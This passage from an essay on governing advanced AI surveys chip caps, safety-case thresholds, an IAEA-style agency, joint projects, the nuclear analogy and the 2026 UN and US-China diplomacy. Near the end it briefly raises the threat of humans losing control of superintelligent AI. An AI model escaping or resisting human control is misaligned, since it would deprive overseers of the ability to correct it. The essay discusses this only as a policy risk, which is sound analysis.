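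Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought that these measures would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that advances in AI could make them less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The limits on chips look much more practical than the limits on research, because a data centre takes up acres of land, while an idea for a better training method may fit on a page and could occur to thousands of people around the world. Szilard could not keep a handful of physics laboratories quiet in 1939, although those scientists had less money at stake than AI companies have now. The agreement might still slow research considerably, because few researchers would devote their careers to work they could not test at scale or publish.

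Belfield's plan is milder than a cap. It would set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time, above which companies would need to show regulators that a training run was acceptably safe. Regulators could later require tests before release. Belfield compares this with the safety cases that nuclear power stations submit before they open. The plan would leave more room for useful research, but regulators would need to be able to tell a safe training run from an unsafe one, and companies often learn what a model can do only after training it.

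Shaw and colleagues describe a third form of science governance, which relies on the professionals themselves. In April 2026 more than a hundred people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories met near the site of the 1975 Asilomar conference. The organisers published seven principles, including human control of nuclear decisions and a duty for developers to help foresee risks, and plan a second conference for April 2027. But AI companies depend on investors and fear losing customers to competitors that move first, so voluntary restraint is likely to be much weaker than it was among the biologists of 1975.

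### An agency or a joint project

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. Belfield describes how one might develop from the network of government institutes that already test advanced models in many countries. The network could agree on common tests, then monitor whether national regulators applied them, and finally send inspectors to data centres. Like the IAEA, the resulting agency would also help countries share the benefits of the technology.

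The IAEA depends on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for much of its authority, so Belfield adds a "Secure Chips Agreement". Under it, only countries whose rules the agency had approved could import the most advanced chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this could work well on the many countries with no other supplier. It would have little power over the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. It would also have less power over China than over most importers, because China designs and makes its own AI chips, although in smaller numbers.

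Hatz reviews two variants. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would have members regulate their own companies, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold chips from non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, add rules for its use and compensate the rest. Countries left out of either club could complain of inequality, as many already do about nuclear weapons.

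Under other proposals, like Forethought's, countries would build advanced AI together, as the members of Intelsat did with satellites. Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and their companies could pool their largest training runs. Developers in one well-guarded project might have less reason to cut corners than those in five competing ones, though the project could also become a world government in practice. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist, whereas a second superintelligence project would bring back the race that the consortium was meant to end.

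### The 2025 review of the nuclear analogy

Hatz examined 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works base the comparison on similar dangers, dual uses and origins in scientific breakthroughs. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is useful everywhere, changes quickly and is developed by private companies. They also say that people disagree about how dangerous AI is; few people doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima.

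Hatz argues that the comparison is valuable despite these differences, as a source of concepts such as deterrence, a way to make radical ideas easier to discuss, and a warning against past mistakes. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. They doubt there will be a broad AI agreement until the leading countries agree on what a stable balance would look like. Baker (2023) is more hopeful. After studying how inspectors checked compliance with nuclear treaties, he thinks AI could become about as manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared verification methods in advance.

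The review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of whether the analogy is a good guide. Hatz included only works that take lessons from the nuclear case and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining nuclear history closely, so the review probably omits some critics of the analogy. Learning from a failed comparison is also less useful than finding a better one. Biology may be closer to AI in some respects, since someone who steals one copy of a pathogen or a model can make more. The prospects are worse on that comparison, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

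### The politics at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN to control what they were building. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*).

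A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He preferred to have the Justice Department watch the technology and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

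Most of the calls for stronger rules came from people without power over the leading companies. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, but neither the United States nor China joined them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The week before, a candidate to succeed him had called for rules like those on nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Chesterman observes that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 had neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. They settled on a scientific panel and regular talks.

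The United States and China have made more modest progress by themselves. On 20 September Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. He kept American limits on chip exports out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later both governments announced that they would set up a channel for these warnings (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said in November that they would also exchange methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

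An alert channel is a form of arms control, like a hotline. If an AI system from the United States or China attacked computers in the other country, a quick call might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the two governments have not announced who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

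In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026), while Trump again opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). These restrictions are the best existing evidence that governments can control the supply of chips, but they also give China a reason to see any chip agreement as a way to hold it back.

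Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use this position to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. Such principles are much easier to agree on than inspections, and they could give inspectors a standard to apply later. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that worries about AI did not justify new global governance.

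### Would global control help the leaders or their rivals?

Sceptics of global control suspect that AI companies ask for regulation to protect themselves from competition. If every developer had to spend $50 million on audits and security, the cost of a $5 billion project would rise by 1 per cent and that of a $100 million project by 50 per cent. Belfield answers that rules should apply only above a high threshold, so that small companies are exempt. This helps most start-ups, but not a challenger that grows large enough to compete with the leaders. A cap on training would protect the leaders more, because whoever had the best model when the cap took effect might keep that advantage until it ended.

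Some evidence counts against the cynical view. Both Altman and Amodei asked governments to prevent any one company or country from gaining too much power over AI. Chesterman points out that technology companies often accept regulation in theory but oppose each specific proposal, which would be odd if they expected regulation to benefit them. They may still want rules too weak to cost them much, and governments could guard against this by having independent experts write the tests.

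Some countries share this suspicion. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned in September against powers that seek "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote models that anyone can download. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing to build such a model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (roughly, "First day of the UN General Assembly in New York: the AI debate was hotter than the nuclear one"). Open models would spread power more evenly, but one that turned out to be dangerous would be almost impossible to withdraw.

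Opponents of restraint in Washington mainly fear that it would give China the lead. If the United States were eight months ahead and stopped for a year while China continued at the same speed, China would end up four months ahead. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country or an agreement that nobody can check, but a weaker one against a verified pause by both countries, which would leave the gap roughly unchanged. Critics can reply that even a small violation might be decisive if it let one side reach superintelligence first. Verification would then have to be very good, and governments have barely begun to test it.

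The disagreement also depends on whether the winner of the race could control the AI it had built. If so, coming second might mean domination by a rival, and a government would accept considerable risks to avoid that. If not, the United States and China would both lose no matter which finished first, and each would be safer if both stopped. Researchers cannot yet say with confidence which is true. A government that is unsure has reason to develop inspection methods now, since these take years to prepare and the government could still decide later whether to sign an agreement.
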